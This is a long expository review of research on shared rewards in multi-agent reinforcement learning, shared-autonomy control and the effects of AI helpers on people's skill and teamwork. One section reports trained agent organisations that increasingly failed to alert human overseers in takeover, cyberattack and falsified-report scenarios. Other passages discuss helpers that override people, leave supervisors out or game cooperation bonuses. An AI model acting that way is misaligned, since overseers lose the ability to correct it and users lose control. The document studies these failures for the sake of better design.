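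### Giving up a shared key

A shared reward can also fail to teach an agent to let its partner contribute. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested this in a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1.0 if both doors are opened. To earn the shared reward, the first agent to use the key must put it down so the other can pick it up.

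Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. An agent that finds the key on the floor can't tell whether its partner left it there or nobody has touched it yet, so Malenfant and Richards call leaving the key a "hidden gift". They named the task after Manitokan, a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains in which people left goods at effigies for others to use.

An agent that keeps the key after opening its door blocks its partner and gains nothing. Yet Malenfant and Richards tried nine learning algorithms, including several designed for credit assignment, and the agents trained with each one opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Some agents learned to open their own door and then keep the key, while others stopped picking it up.

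Dropping the key is hard to learn because it brings no immediate reward and leads to one only if the partner then finds the key, reaches its door and opens it, which rarely happens early in training. When Malenfant and Richards also gave each agent its own last action as an input, one of the simpler algorithms learned to share the key, though its success varied a lot between runs. Adding a term to the learning rule to account for how the shared reward changes as agents learn made the algorithm more reliable.

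Another experiment tested each part of the reward alone, using the algorithm that had learned to share. With only the individual reward of 0.5 for an agent's own door, cooperation disappeared and whichever agent reached the key first used it. With only the shared reward of 1.0, the agents still cooperated sometimes, but much less than with both. The shared reward gave the right incentive, but the agents also needed the individual reward to learn what the key was for.

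Malenfant and Richards also tried other rewards. A bonus for dropping the key after opening the door sped up learning. A penalty for still holding the key after opening the door had the same purpose, but the agents seemed to respond by avoiding the key altogether. A penalty for getting in the user's way could similarly teach a helper to stay out of the kitchen.

All the agents in these experiments were artificial. A person who needed the key could ask for it, but a helper that never received such requests in training might not know how to respond.

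### Required and optional cooperation

The key task requires cooperation, because neither agent can open both doors alone. Cooperation is optional in tasks that either agent could finish alone. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) compares the two situations in Overcooked. In one kitchen, a counter separates the players, so they must pass ingredients across it to make soup. In the other, each player can reach everything and make soup alone, but they can save time by passing onions over the middle counter.

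To measure cooperation, Biswas and colleagues looked for pairs of actions in which one player's action makes the other's possible. If the human puts an onion on the counter and the AI agent picks it up, the two are interdependent at that moment. The researchers call this constructive interdependence if it meets two further conditions:

- The object must contribute to the goal, as an onion does if it ends up in a soup that somebody serves.
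- The object must not go in circles. The giver can't get it back in the same state, and the receiver can't have held it in that state before.

The second condition means that two players who keep passing the same onion back and forth don't score highly for cooperation.

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 university students, 5 for a pilot and 31 for the final study. They paired the students with agents from four well-known training methods, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. All four train an agent with a varied set of artificial partners, mainly on the reward for delivered soups, which both players share.

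| Agent | Reward, optional | Constructive handovers, optional | Human attempts ignored, optional | Reward, required | Constructive handovers, required | Human attempts ignored, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

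The agents ignored between 70% and 98% of the students' attempts to cooperate when cooperation was optional. COLE earned more reward in the kitchen where cooperation was optional than in the one that required it, despite about a sixth as many constructive handovers. The correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 when cooperation was required and 0.19 when it was optional.

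The high correlation is unsurprising, since players in the divided kitchen have to pass items across to make soup. The low correlation matters more for evaluating helpers, because it means a pair's score is a poor indicator of whether they worked together when they had a choice. The team's score won't show when a person has made up for an unhelpful agent by doing most of the cooking.

The figures for ignored attempts probably overstate how often an agent turned down a real offer. The study counts putting an onion on the counter as an attempt because the partner could pick it up, but a player may just want to free their hands. Even in the divided kitchen, where the agents had to cooperate, they ignored about 40% of attempts.

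A test with a scripted partner avoids most of this uncertainty. Biswas and colleagues programmed one chef to keep putting onions on the counter in the optional kitchen, and left the AI agent playing the other chef to take them to the pot and serve the soup. COLE ignored 89% of these onions and MEP ignored 76%. HSP and FCP ignored all of them and delivered no soup.

When the agents played with copies of themselves in the same kitchen, the COLE and HSP pairs both scored 120, but the COLE pair averaged 10.2 constructive handovers and the HSP pair 1.8. Training that compared only the total scores would not favor either way of playing.

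### Good arrangements that agents miss

Indifference can't be the whole explanation, because passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them around it. Agents that learn to work alone anyway are missing a better arrangement. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, list this problem, which they call shadowed equilibria, among five reasons why agents that learn separately fail to coordinate. An equilibrium is an arrangement in which neither player can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Agents can miss a good equilibrium and settle on a worse one if attempts to reach the good one lower the reward unless both players make them at once.

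The climbing game in their survey illustrates how this happens. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent chooses B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent chooses C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, which they get when both choose A. But at the start of training, the partner's choices are close to random. If the partner chooses each option a third of the time, the agent averages −6.3 for A, −5.7 for B and 1.7 for C, so it learns to choose C. The partner learns to choose C in the same way, so they get 5.

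From there the agent can improve the result to 6 by switching to B, and the partner can then improve it to 7 by also switching to B. Then they are stuck, because if either tries A alone, both get −30. The agent does better with B unless the partner chooses A nearly half the time and B otherwise. The shared reward gives both an incentive to reach 11, but learning one step at a time doesn't take them there.

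Putting an onion on the counter poses a milder version of the same problem, because it saves time only if the partner picks the onion up and otherwise wastes it. An agent trained with partners who rarely use the counter will learn to carry its own onions and may never learn what to do when a person leaves one for it. Matignon and colleagues studied agents that learn at the same time. A helper trained with fixed partners avoids that complication, but it still learns only the kinds of cooperation those partners are capable of.

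### A bonus for cooperating

Since the score alone didn't teach the agents to cooperate, Biswas and colleagues tried rewarding cooperation directly. In a preliminary experiment, they trained agents with three of the methods using the reward

r = task reward + 0.3 × constructive interdependence

Constructive interdependence rose throughout training with the bonus and barely changed without it. The task reward was about the same in both cases, so the agents cooperated more without earning less reward.

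The agents didn't gain points either, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the extra handovers had led to a faster way of making soup, the task reward should have risen. Biswas and colleagues report only training curves and did not test the new agents with people, so it is unclear whether a human partner would have found them more cooperative.

The bonus could also reward unnecessary handovers. An agent standing beside the pot could leave its onion on the counter for its partner instead of putting it in the pot. The handover counts as constructive because the onion still ends up in a soup and isn't passed back and forth. If the lost time reduces the team reward by 0.2 and the handover earns a bonus of 0.3, the agent does better by making it.

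A large bonus for assisting would also keep the helper cooperating when it should take over. In the version of the numerical example where the helper's work alone is worth 12 and assisting leads to 10, any bonus above 2 would do this. It is safer to use Biswas and colleagues' measure to check how a pair works together than to have the helper maximise it.

### One reward for nine agents

The largest of these tests of a shared reward comes from the company General Reasoning. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as an organisation of agents. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, who share files and talk on a message board. All of them run on the same model. At the end of a task, the training algorithm adds up everything the organisation earned and gives the same credit to every word the agents wrote.

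Zarov and colleagues did not estimate what each agent had contributed, but they added penalties, including one for faulty commands and one for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed. The second penalty stopped the chief executive from learning to do everything alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have kept hiring specialists under a shared reward alone.

The average score on 16 tests not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. After training, the organisation with eight specialists beat the same model working as a single agent on 12 of the 16 tests, and its average over all 16 was 3.6 points higher. The gains were large on an advanced test of mathematical proofs (from 23.8% to 39.0%) and on a test of professional work (from 21.4% to 37.0%). The single agent did better on two of the three programming tests.

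Much of the gain came from doing more computation. When a single agent had to write as much as the whole organisation before it could submit an answer, it recovered about four-fifths of the improvement on the tests where the organisation was ahead. Eight agents working separately, with a ninth run of the model choosing the best answer, came within a point of the organisation on average. The organisation had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar scores in about a third of the single agent's time.

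The specialists did not obviously become lazy. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67% over training, and the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. In software projects, coding became concentrated in one lead engineer, while more of the others tested and reviewed the code. But Zarov and colleagues did not measure how much each specialist contributed, so some of this activity may have been of little use.

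They also did not train the organisation with individual credit for comparison, or a single agent with the same amount of computation. Their result shows that a team of language models can learn without individual credit, at least with large batches of training data, but not that individual credit would have been worse. In Moghaddasi's wildfire simulation, a team of eight agents did better with individual credit.

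Training on a shared reward did not make the agents more cooperative in every situation. Zarov and colleagues tested them in a stag hunt, a game in which eight agents each choose between a safe reward of 4 and a larger one they get only if at least six choose it. The share choosing the larger reward fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward more often, but their language did not become more selfish. Like the agents in the climbing game, they gave up a better result because they could not rely on the others.

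### Reporting to people outside the team

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether the agents would report serious problems to humans. They built three scenarios based on a July 2026 incident in which isolated AI agents coordinated over an improvised message board and none alerted a human. They ran each scenario 30 times at each of ten training stages.

In all three, the agents almost always refused to do anything harmful. None took control from the human committee in the takeover scenario, none joined the cyberattack, and at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. However, how often they told anybody did change.

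| Scenario | Reports after 50 training steps | Lowest level | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 onwards | At most 7% |
| Joining a cyberattack | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% |
| Falsified safety report | 68% of engineers | 36% | 53% |

In the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, reporting fell early and stayed low. In the safety-report scenario, it recovered to 68% at step 190 before dropping again. The change from step 50 to step 200 in that scenario was not statistically significant.

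The agents still recognised that something was wrong in nearly every run, except at the last stage of the cyberattack scenario, when only 70% of runs had an agent that considered alerting anyone. For the last three stages of that scenario, the researchers also had to change the model behind the agents urging the attack. That change can't explain the decline in reporting, because reporting had already fallen to between 0% and 3% by step 150.

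Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it. They did not isolate this cause, which would require training a second model in the same way but with a reward for useful reports, and a third without teammates. Without the third model, they cannot rule out that long training on difficult tasks caused the decline, whether or not the reward was shared.

### Who counts as the team

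If their suggestion is right, the decline came from how they defined the team. The reward covered the work of up to nine agents, and no human contributed to it. An agent could raise the score by sending a message that helped a teammate, but messaging a human overseer only took time.

The same could happen with a single helper if its reward leaves out what a person contributes. Suppose a helper can finish a task straight away and score 10, or first explain its work to its supervisor and score 9.9. The supervisor reads the explanations and, in one task out of twenty, catches a mistake that would have reduced the value of the work by 5 points. Explaining therefore saves 0.25 points per task on average and loses only 0.1, so the helper should do it. But if the score is calculated before anyone discovers such mistakes, the helper gets a higher score by leaving the supervisor out.

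Calling the supervisor a member of the team makes no difference unless the reward depends on how well the supervisor's work goes. A designer could delay scoring until mistakes have come to light, or plant some mistakes during training and reward the helper when the supervisor finds them. The helper must not be able to tell which mistakes were planted, or it may learn to explain only those.

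## Helpers that share the controls with a human

In shared autonomy, a person and an AI jointly control one machine, such as a robot arm, a drone or a car. Crowding out can be hard to notice because the person may still be moving the joystick while the machine does something else.

Shared control repeats three steps many times a second. The person gives a command. The system estimates what the person wants to achieve, or how good the command is. A rule then determines whether the machine carries out the person's command, the system's own command or a mixture of the two.

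### Blending two commands

The standard way to mix commands is policy blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, used to describe several earlier methods in one framework. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, write the rule as

a_output = α · a_robot + (1 − α) · a_user

where α is the robot's share of control. At 0 the person controls the machine alone, and at 1 the robot does. Suppose a driver steers 10° to the left and the system steers 20° to the right.

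| α | Calculation (right is positive) | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | Steers 10° left |
| 0.25 | 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 | Steers 2.5° left |
| 1/3 | 6.7 − 6.7 = 0 | Goes straight ahead |
| 0.8 | 16 − 2 = 14 | Steers 14° right |

When α is 0.8, the car goes right even though the driver turns the wheel left. That helps if the system has detected a cyclist the driver missed, but it also stops a driver from turning into their own street. Averaging can also produce a command that neither the driver nor the system would choose. If they were steering around opposite sides of a tree, the car would hit it when α was one third.

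Many systems raise α as they become more confident about the person's goal. The person then has the least control when their goal is most obvious, even if they could easily reach it alone. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from a user study that α should also depend on how much the robot can rely on the user, and on who the user is.

### Acting before the goal is clear

A system that waits until it is sure of the person's goal gives no help at the start. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell developed a method called hindsight optimization that can help earlier. It assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates these probabilities as the person gives commands. It then chooses the action with the best average value across the goals.

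Suppose a person is steering a robot hand towards one of two cups, and there is a 60% chance they want the left one. Moving forward is worth 6 whichever cup they want. Moving left is worth 8 if they want the left cup and −4 if they want the right one, for an average of 3.2. The hand should therefore move forward, and turn left only when the probability that they want the left cup passes 83%.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such methods usually need a list of possible goals, a model of how the machine moves and a model of how people behave when pursuing each goal. If the person wants a spoon but the list has only cups, the system will treat their commands as evidence that they want one of the cups.

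### Staying close to the person's command

Reddy and colleagues trained a helper without any of this information. A neural network learned by trial and error how valuable each action was, given the situation and the person's latest command. The helper then discarded every action that was much worse than the best one and carried out the remaining action closest to the command.

A tolerance between 0 and 1 sets how much worse than the best action the person's choice can be. Reddy and colleagues also call it α, but here a higher value gives the person more control. Suppose the actions are worth 10, 8.5, 7 and 0, and the person chooses the one worth 7. With a tolerance of 0.2, only actions worth at least 8 are allowed, so the helper overrides the person. With a tolerance of 0.4, the minimum falls to 6, so the helper allows the person's choice.

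Without a tolerance, the helper would always take the action with the highest estimated value. The task reward doesn't depend on who chose the action, so it favours overriding a weak operator. Suppose a novice's commands land a drone 40% of the time and the helper's land it 60% of the time. A helper rewarded only for landings should override the novice every time, even if the novice could reach 80% with practice.

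Reddy and colleagues saw this with simulated pilots in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The helper could not see the flags and had to infer their position from the pilot's commands. A tolerance of about 0.5 worked best for two moderately flawed pilots, one that was slow to change its actions and one that sometimes chose them at random. A tolerance of 0 worked best for a pilot that steered towards the flags but ignored gravity. At that setting, the helper used the pilot's commands only to infer where to land.

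Reddy and colleagues had a practical reason to leave people more control. People steer by watching what their last command did, so their commands get worse if the helper keeps overriding them. The helper would then have more reason to override them, and a person could end up looking less capable than they are.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander with a tolerance of 0.6. All of them landed more often and crashed less often with the helper than without it. The pairs landed more often than the helper alone, but also crashed more often. Some players thought the helper was inconsistent and steadied the craft too much, which slowed the descent.

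In a smaller test, four people flew a real drone that had to land on a pad with its camera facing an object known only to the pilot. With the helper, they tended to turn the camera first and then let the helper fly to the pad. They handed over the part of the flying that the helper was good at and kept the part that only they could do.

### Charging for overrides or limiting them

In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) discourage the helper from overriding the person by subtracting a penalty λ from its task reward each time it replaces the person's action. If an override would raise the task reward by 0.5, the helper makes it when λ is 0.2 but not when λ is 1.

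The same penalty protects a skilled person more than a weak one. If a novice's command is 5 points worse than the helper's, a penalty of 1 does not prevent the override. A penalty above 5 would prevent it, but then the helper would also leave mistakes that lose 4 points uncorrected.

Choosing λ by hand is difficult because it depends on the scale of the task reward. Tan and colleagues therefore let the designer choose an acceptable rate of overrides, c, and adjust λ during training:

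λ ← λ − η(c − I)

where I is 1 if the helper has just overridden the person and 0 if it hasn't, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If c is 0.1 and η is 0.01, each override raises λ by 0.009 and each command that goes through lowers it by 0.001. The two balance when the helper overrides one command in ten.

Their other method gives the helper a fixed number of overrides. After those are used up, every command from the person goes through. This guarantees a limit, but the helper could run out just before an emergency. Both methods did better than Reddy and colleagues' method in Lunar Lander and Super Mario Bros., though Tan and colleagues tested them only with simulated players.

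Some evaluations of shared control favor helpers that leave less to the human. *AURA* (2026), which presents a system for navigating city streets, measures efficiency by the percentage of time under human control, where lower is better. This makes sense if the aim is to save an operator's time. But if a designer rewarded the helper for lowering this percentage, the helper would gain by keeping the person away from the controls even when the person drove better.

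### Overriding only when every goal agrees

A penalty makes all overrides less attractive, including useful ones. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, argue that a helper should avoid only unnecessary overrides. Their method, interventional diffusion assistance (IDA), replaces the person's action only if the helper's action is better for every goal the person might have.

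To apply the rule, they train an expert that is given the goal, and use it to estimate the value Q of each action. For each possible goal, the helper's action scores +1 if it has a higher value than the person's and −1 if it has a lower one. The helper takes over only if the average score is 1. Suppose there are nine possible landing sites and the helper's action is better for eight of them. The average is (8 − 1)/9, or 0.78, so the craft follows the person's command. If the craft is about to flip over, the helper's action is better wherever the person wants to land, so the helper takes over.

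This protects people whose goals the system cannot see, but it does not protect weak operators in general. If there is only one possible goal, the helper overrides the person whenever its own action is even slightly better. The values also assume that the expert will take over from the next moment, so a command that an expert could recover from may go through even if the person who gave it will crash.

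Eight people played Lunar Lander in sets of 30 rounds alone, with a helper that constantly adjusted their commands, or with IDA. They did not know which setup they were using.

| | Landed at the target | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Constant helper | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

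The constant helper prevented more crashes than IDA, but it often kept people from landing at all or led them to the wrong place. It did even more harm in a simulated task in which a robot arm had to touch targets. A simulated expert pilot hit 18.8 targets a minute both alone and with IDA, but none with the constant helper. The constant helper had no information about where the targets were, so it blocked the expert's moves toward them.

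McMahan and colleagues also compared their rule with Tan and colleagues' penalty, using the same type of helper network. The simulated pilot that made random errors landed 83% of the time with the new rule and 58% with the penalty. The slow pilot landed 96% of the time with the new rule and 76% with the penalty.

Newer systems also choose between whole plans. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) describes a car that selects the driver's plan or its own, depending on its confidence in each. Another option is to let the person choose when to hand over control. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) studied this in a laboratory, with clinicians steering a robot used for procedures inside blood vessels. The AI performed poorly alone, but clinicians succeeded slightly more often when they decided which sections to give it than when they controlled the robot directly. They used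 the AI where it seemed useful and took back control when it became unreliable.

### When people prefer less help

Collier and colleagues measured how blending affects people's sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions are causing what happens. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a can. The researchers varied α without telling participants its value, then asked whether they agreed with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

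Sense of agency fell as α rose, while the arm took shorter paths. Across attempts, people who felt more in control tended to take longer paths, with a correlation of 0.52. The drop in sense of agency is more informative than the shorter paths, which are unsurprising because the system had the correct goal and always steered straight towards it. The trade-off was not absolute, since some attempts with a high α combined a nearly direct path with a neutral or better rating.

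The participants could then set α themselves with a dial. In 53.6% of the attempts they kept it near 0.5 on average, and in 20.3% near 1. They used no assistance in only 4.7%. This is weak evidence of what people prefer, because the dial started each attempt at 0.5, which may have drawn people towards that value.

Several other studies found that people accept worse performance or more work in exchange for control. Collier and colleagues describe one in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. The automatic mode took much less effort, but those who controlled the arm manually were more satisfied at the end. In another, people with limited mobility tended to prefer robot feeding systems that gave them more control but required more effort. *SAPS* (2026) cites a study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some gave up the best task performance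 to keep control.

People don't always want less help, though. The players in McMahan and colleagues' study rated IDA as the easiest way to play. They felt their inputs affected the spacecraft about as much with IDA as when they played alone, and more than with the constant helper. Most of them could hardly land without help, so preventing a crash may have given them more opportunity to steer.

A person's sense of agency also depends on how they delegate. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) asked people about four levels of autonomy in household robots. People largely kept their sense of agency when they had programmed the robot themselves, even though it then acted without them. For risky tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, they more strongly preferred robots that gave them control.

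Collier and colleagues suggest monitoring the angle between the direction a person commands and the direction the machine takes, because larger angles went with a weaker sense of agency. A designer could limit this angle during use, but that would protect only the sense of agency, and people can feel in control without learning to do the task.

### What happens when the help stops

Some of the clearest evidence of lost skill comes from problem-solving tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) compared people who had AI help for 12 problems with people who had none. While they had help, the AI group solved more problems and gave up less often. After losing it, they solved 57% of the remaining problems and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%. More people seem to have dropped out of the group without AI, which may have left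 it with stronger participants and exaggerated the difference.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse afterwards, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. The researchers varied the cost of asking, but people still decided for themselves whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

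Help with the controls can also improve skill. In *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (Wada, 2019), 18 infrequent drivers practised reverse parking in a simulator. For two groups of six, a motor turned the steering wheel towards the correct path during ten attempts, gently for one group and more strongly for the other. A third group practised without the motor. After it was switched off, both assisted groups still followed the path significantly better than at the start, while the third group's improvement was not significant.

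The motor corrected the drivers through the wheel they were holding, so they could feel each error as they made it. Wada argues that such a system should not be able to park the car by itself, so that drivers have to stay involved. The groups were small, however, and the drivers took the test straight after practising, with the surrounding cars in the same positions.

### Practice on the skill a learner is ready for

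Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, used blended control to find out what a learner should practise. They drew on an idea from education, the zone of proximal development, which is what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. If a driver brakes well with help and badly without it, braking is a good skill to practise next.

Fifty people who had never driven on a race track drove a simulated one. Everybody began with two laps alone, then two with blended control, then one more alone. The first 20 people helped test whether the system could choose the right skill. With α at 0.8, its choices agreed with a professional racing coach's more than 90% of the time.

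The researchers randomly assigned the other 30 to five minutes of practice either alone or with targeted help. The targeted help left one control, such as the throttle, entirely to the learner and took 80% of the control over steering and braking. Everybody then drove three laps alone.

Drivers' lap times fell by 29 seconds after targeted help and by 11 seconds after self-practice, compared with their first laps. The drivers who had targeted help also left their lane far less often and drove more smoothly. Some found the practice hard. One noticed no improvement while steering with the system but did notice one afterwards.

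The experiment shows that a helper can do much of the driving and still teach, at least when learners are tested immediately after five minutes of practice. It does not show that targeted help teaches better than ordinary blending, because no group spent those five minutes practising with blended control. The system also told learners which skill to work on, so some of the benefit may have come from that advice.

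### Proximal State Nudging

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, added the missing comparison between the expected results with and without help. Their method uses the gap between the two, scaled to a number between 0 and 1, to estimate how learnable a situation is. It then guides the learner towards situations they are likely to learn from. The gap is small when the learner can already manage alone or when the situation is too hard even with help.

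The system scores each possible route as half its average learnability plus half its task reward. A route with a learnability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9 scores 0.55, while one with a learnability of 0.7 and a reward of 0.6 scores 0.65, so the system chooses the second. It also gives control back to the human where there is more to learn, by multiplying its own share of control, α, by one minus the learnability. If α starts at 0.8, it falls to 0.24 on the second route.

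Learnability is the helper's marginal contribution in a given situation, so a helper that tried to increase it could do so by weakening the person. In the human experiments, however, Srivastava and colleagues estimated learnability beforehand from other novices' driving and kept it fixed.

Sixty people practised in a driving simulator, 30 on the race track and 30 on parallel parking. For each task, one group of ten practised with the new method, one with ordinary blending and one alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practice.

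On the race track, lap times improved about five times as much with the new method as with ordinary blending. Drivers using the new method also had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as those who practised alone. Practising alone improved lap times significantly more than the new method did, but the new method did better on smoothness and on similarity to an expert's driving.

The new method's largest reported advantage was in parking. When drivers started from an angle they hadn't practised, it produced more than seven times the improvement of ordinary blending. The statistically strong differences were mainly at this angle. The new method also led to fewer collisions during parking practice than self-practice did, but ordinary blending led to fewer still.

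A ratio of seven can also come from a very small improvement in the comparison group. That group used ordinary blending with an α of 0.8, so its drivers had only a fifth of the control. Srivastava and colleagues set α to 0.1 in their Lunar Lander simulations because higher values made the simulated learners worse on their own without improving assisted performance. A lower α might therefore have taught the drivers more.

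The experiment took about an hour, and the researchers did not retest anyone later. Most participants were students learning an unfamiliar task. The results therefore show that the form of assistance can affect early learning, but not whether it preserves an existing skill or how long the benefit lasts.

### Telling a teacher from a substitute

Suppose a person scores 5 alone and 9 together with either of two helpers. One helper teaches the person, who can then score 7 alone. The other does part of the work, and the person still scores 5 alone.

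| | Pair's result | Person alone afterwards | Helper's marginal contribution afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper that teaches | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Helper that substitutes | 9 | 5 | 4 |

As in the filing example, a reward for the pair's result treats the two helpers equally, while a reward for a helper's marginal contribution, measured afterwards, favours the one that substitutes for the person. Only the test the person takes without help shows which helper taught them anything.

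Assisted results can be misleading. In a study with puzzles, Wu and colleagues used people's performance with an AI to predict their later performance without it, and the predictions were too high for those who had asked for help.

In Wada's parking results, the drivers who improved most with help also tended to improve most afterwards, with a correlation of 0.73. This correlation doesn't show which kind of assistance teaches better, because it compares drivers who used the same kind. The link also may not be real, because both improvements are measured from the same starting error, so drivers who began with an unusually bad attempt would tend to show a large improvement in both.

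A test without help also needs a comparison group, because people improve with practice. If the person in the example would have reached 7.5 by practising alone, the first helper taught them less than practice would have. Without the self-practice group, the five-fold advantage in lap times would have looked like a clear success for *Proximal State Nudging*, but drivers got faster by practising alone. They also crashed more than twice as often, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

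## How people and workplaces respond when AI takes over tasks

A helper's measured contribution can also grow because of how people react to it. Suppose the person in the numerical example becomes less careful because the helper is there to catch mistakes. The person's work alone would then be worth 6 instead of 9, and the pair's result would fall from 10 to 9.5. A designer who holds the person's behaviour fixed would credit the helper with 3.5 instead of 1, although the helper assists exactly as before and the team does worse.

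People may also lose track of who is doing what, or their colleagues may start asking the AI instead of them. In each case people do less and the AI seems to do more, which would also happen if the AI had learned to crowd them out. The cause matters because different causes need different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Is it an effect of the helper's reward? |
|---|---|---|
| The helper's learned behaviour | The helper claims tasks before the person can | Yes |
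| The worker's response | The person stops checking because the helper checks | No |
| The employer's choice | The firm stops hiring people for the task | No |

Changing the reward removes only the first cause. A helper rewarded for the team's result could learn to account for how the worker responds, but only if it trains with people who respond the same way.

### A stronger player in a weaker team

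Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, studied what happens when an AI that is better than most people joins a human team. Kogut describes the experiment in Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024). Participants played Dash and Dine, a one-minute Nintendo Switch game in which players collect ingredients for recipes. They played in 110 two-person teams, with two teams sharing a screen as a "firm" of four. After six of the 12 rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in AI player.

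In solo play, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients a round and the humans averaged 6.4. Only 3% of the humans did better than the AI. If solo scores added up, replacing an average player with the AI would raise a pair's score by about 9%. Instead, in the first round after the replacement, teams with an AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that kept both members. The gap was about half as large over the next four rounds and disappeared by the last round. Over all six rounds, the loss averaged about 4%.

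Coordination was part of the problem. Columbia Business School reports that people became worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into other players more often. The human players also collected less themselves. A manager who compared individual scores might have blamed them for the team's decline, even though they had played well enough before their partner changed.

The neighbouring team's score also dropped in the first round, although that team had kept both its human members. This drop accounted for half of the firm's loss. Measuring only the team that the AI joined would have missed that half.

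Losing any familiar partner can disrupt a team, so the 8% may not be entirely an effect of AI. Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut (2019), in their *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"*, planned to account for this by having another human replace the missing player in some teams. Kogut says that departures in general disrupted routines, but that only the AI's arrival spread the disruption to the neighbouring team. The spillover is therefore better evidence of an effect specific to AI than the 8% is.

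Low- and medium-skilled teams did worse with the AI, while the most skilled players' teams collected slightly more than before. The effect also faded, which suggests that people can learn to work around an unfamiliar partner, at least in a one-minute game with simple rules.

Motivation also fell. The researchers paid bonuses for the whole team's performance, so a stronger partner could have earned the humans more money, yet 84% of respondents preferred their human teammates. Kogut attributes the lower motivation, effort and trust to teams becoming less sociable. This may depend on the kind of AI. The game's AI player couldn't discuss a plan or apologise for a collision. In a field experiment with generative AI, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, found that people reported more positive emotions, and linked this to the AI's ability to communicate in ordinary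 language.

### Attention and the accuracy of advice

The human partner in the video game had to keep moving, but someone who receives written recommendations can simply accept them. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people pay less attention when the recommendations are more accurate.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and chose which applicants to interview based on their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a correct answer. Recruiters worked at their usual hourly rate and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned them to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

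The first 12 applications were for practice. The table shows results for the other 32, after Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The time and accuracy for each AI group are the averages of the group without AI plus the estimated effects for that AI group.

| AI's accuracy | Seconds per application | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 | – | 72.3% |
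| About 75% | 30.2 | 53% | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 18.8 | 74% | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 18.8 | 85% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, who spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence for visibly flawed tools making people work harder than for good tools making them careless. Recruiters in every group clicked to see more of an application about equally often.

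The evidence that worse AI led to better decisions is weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it into a score from 1 to 10. The 75% AI raised the average score by about 0.3 and the 85% AI raised it by about 0.1. The difference between the two was borderline statistically significant.

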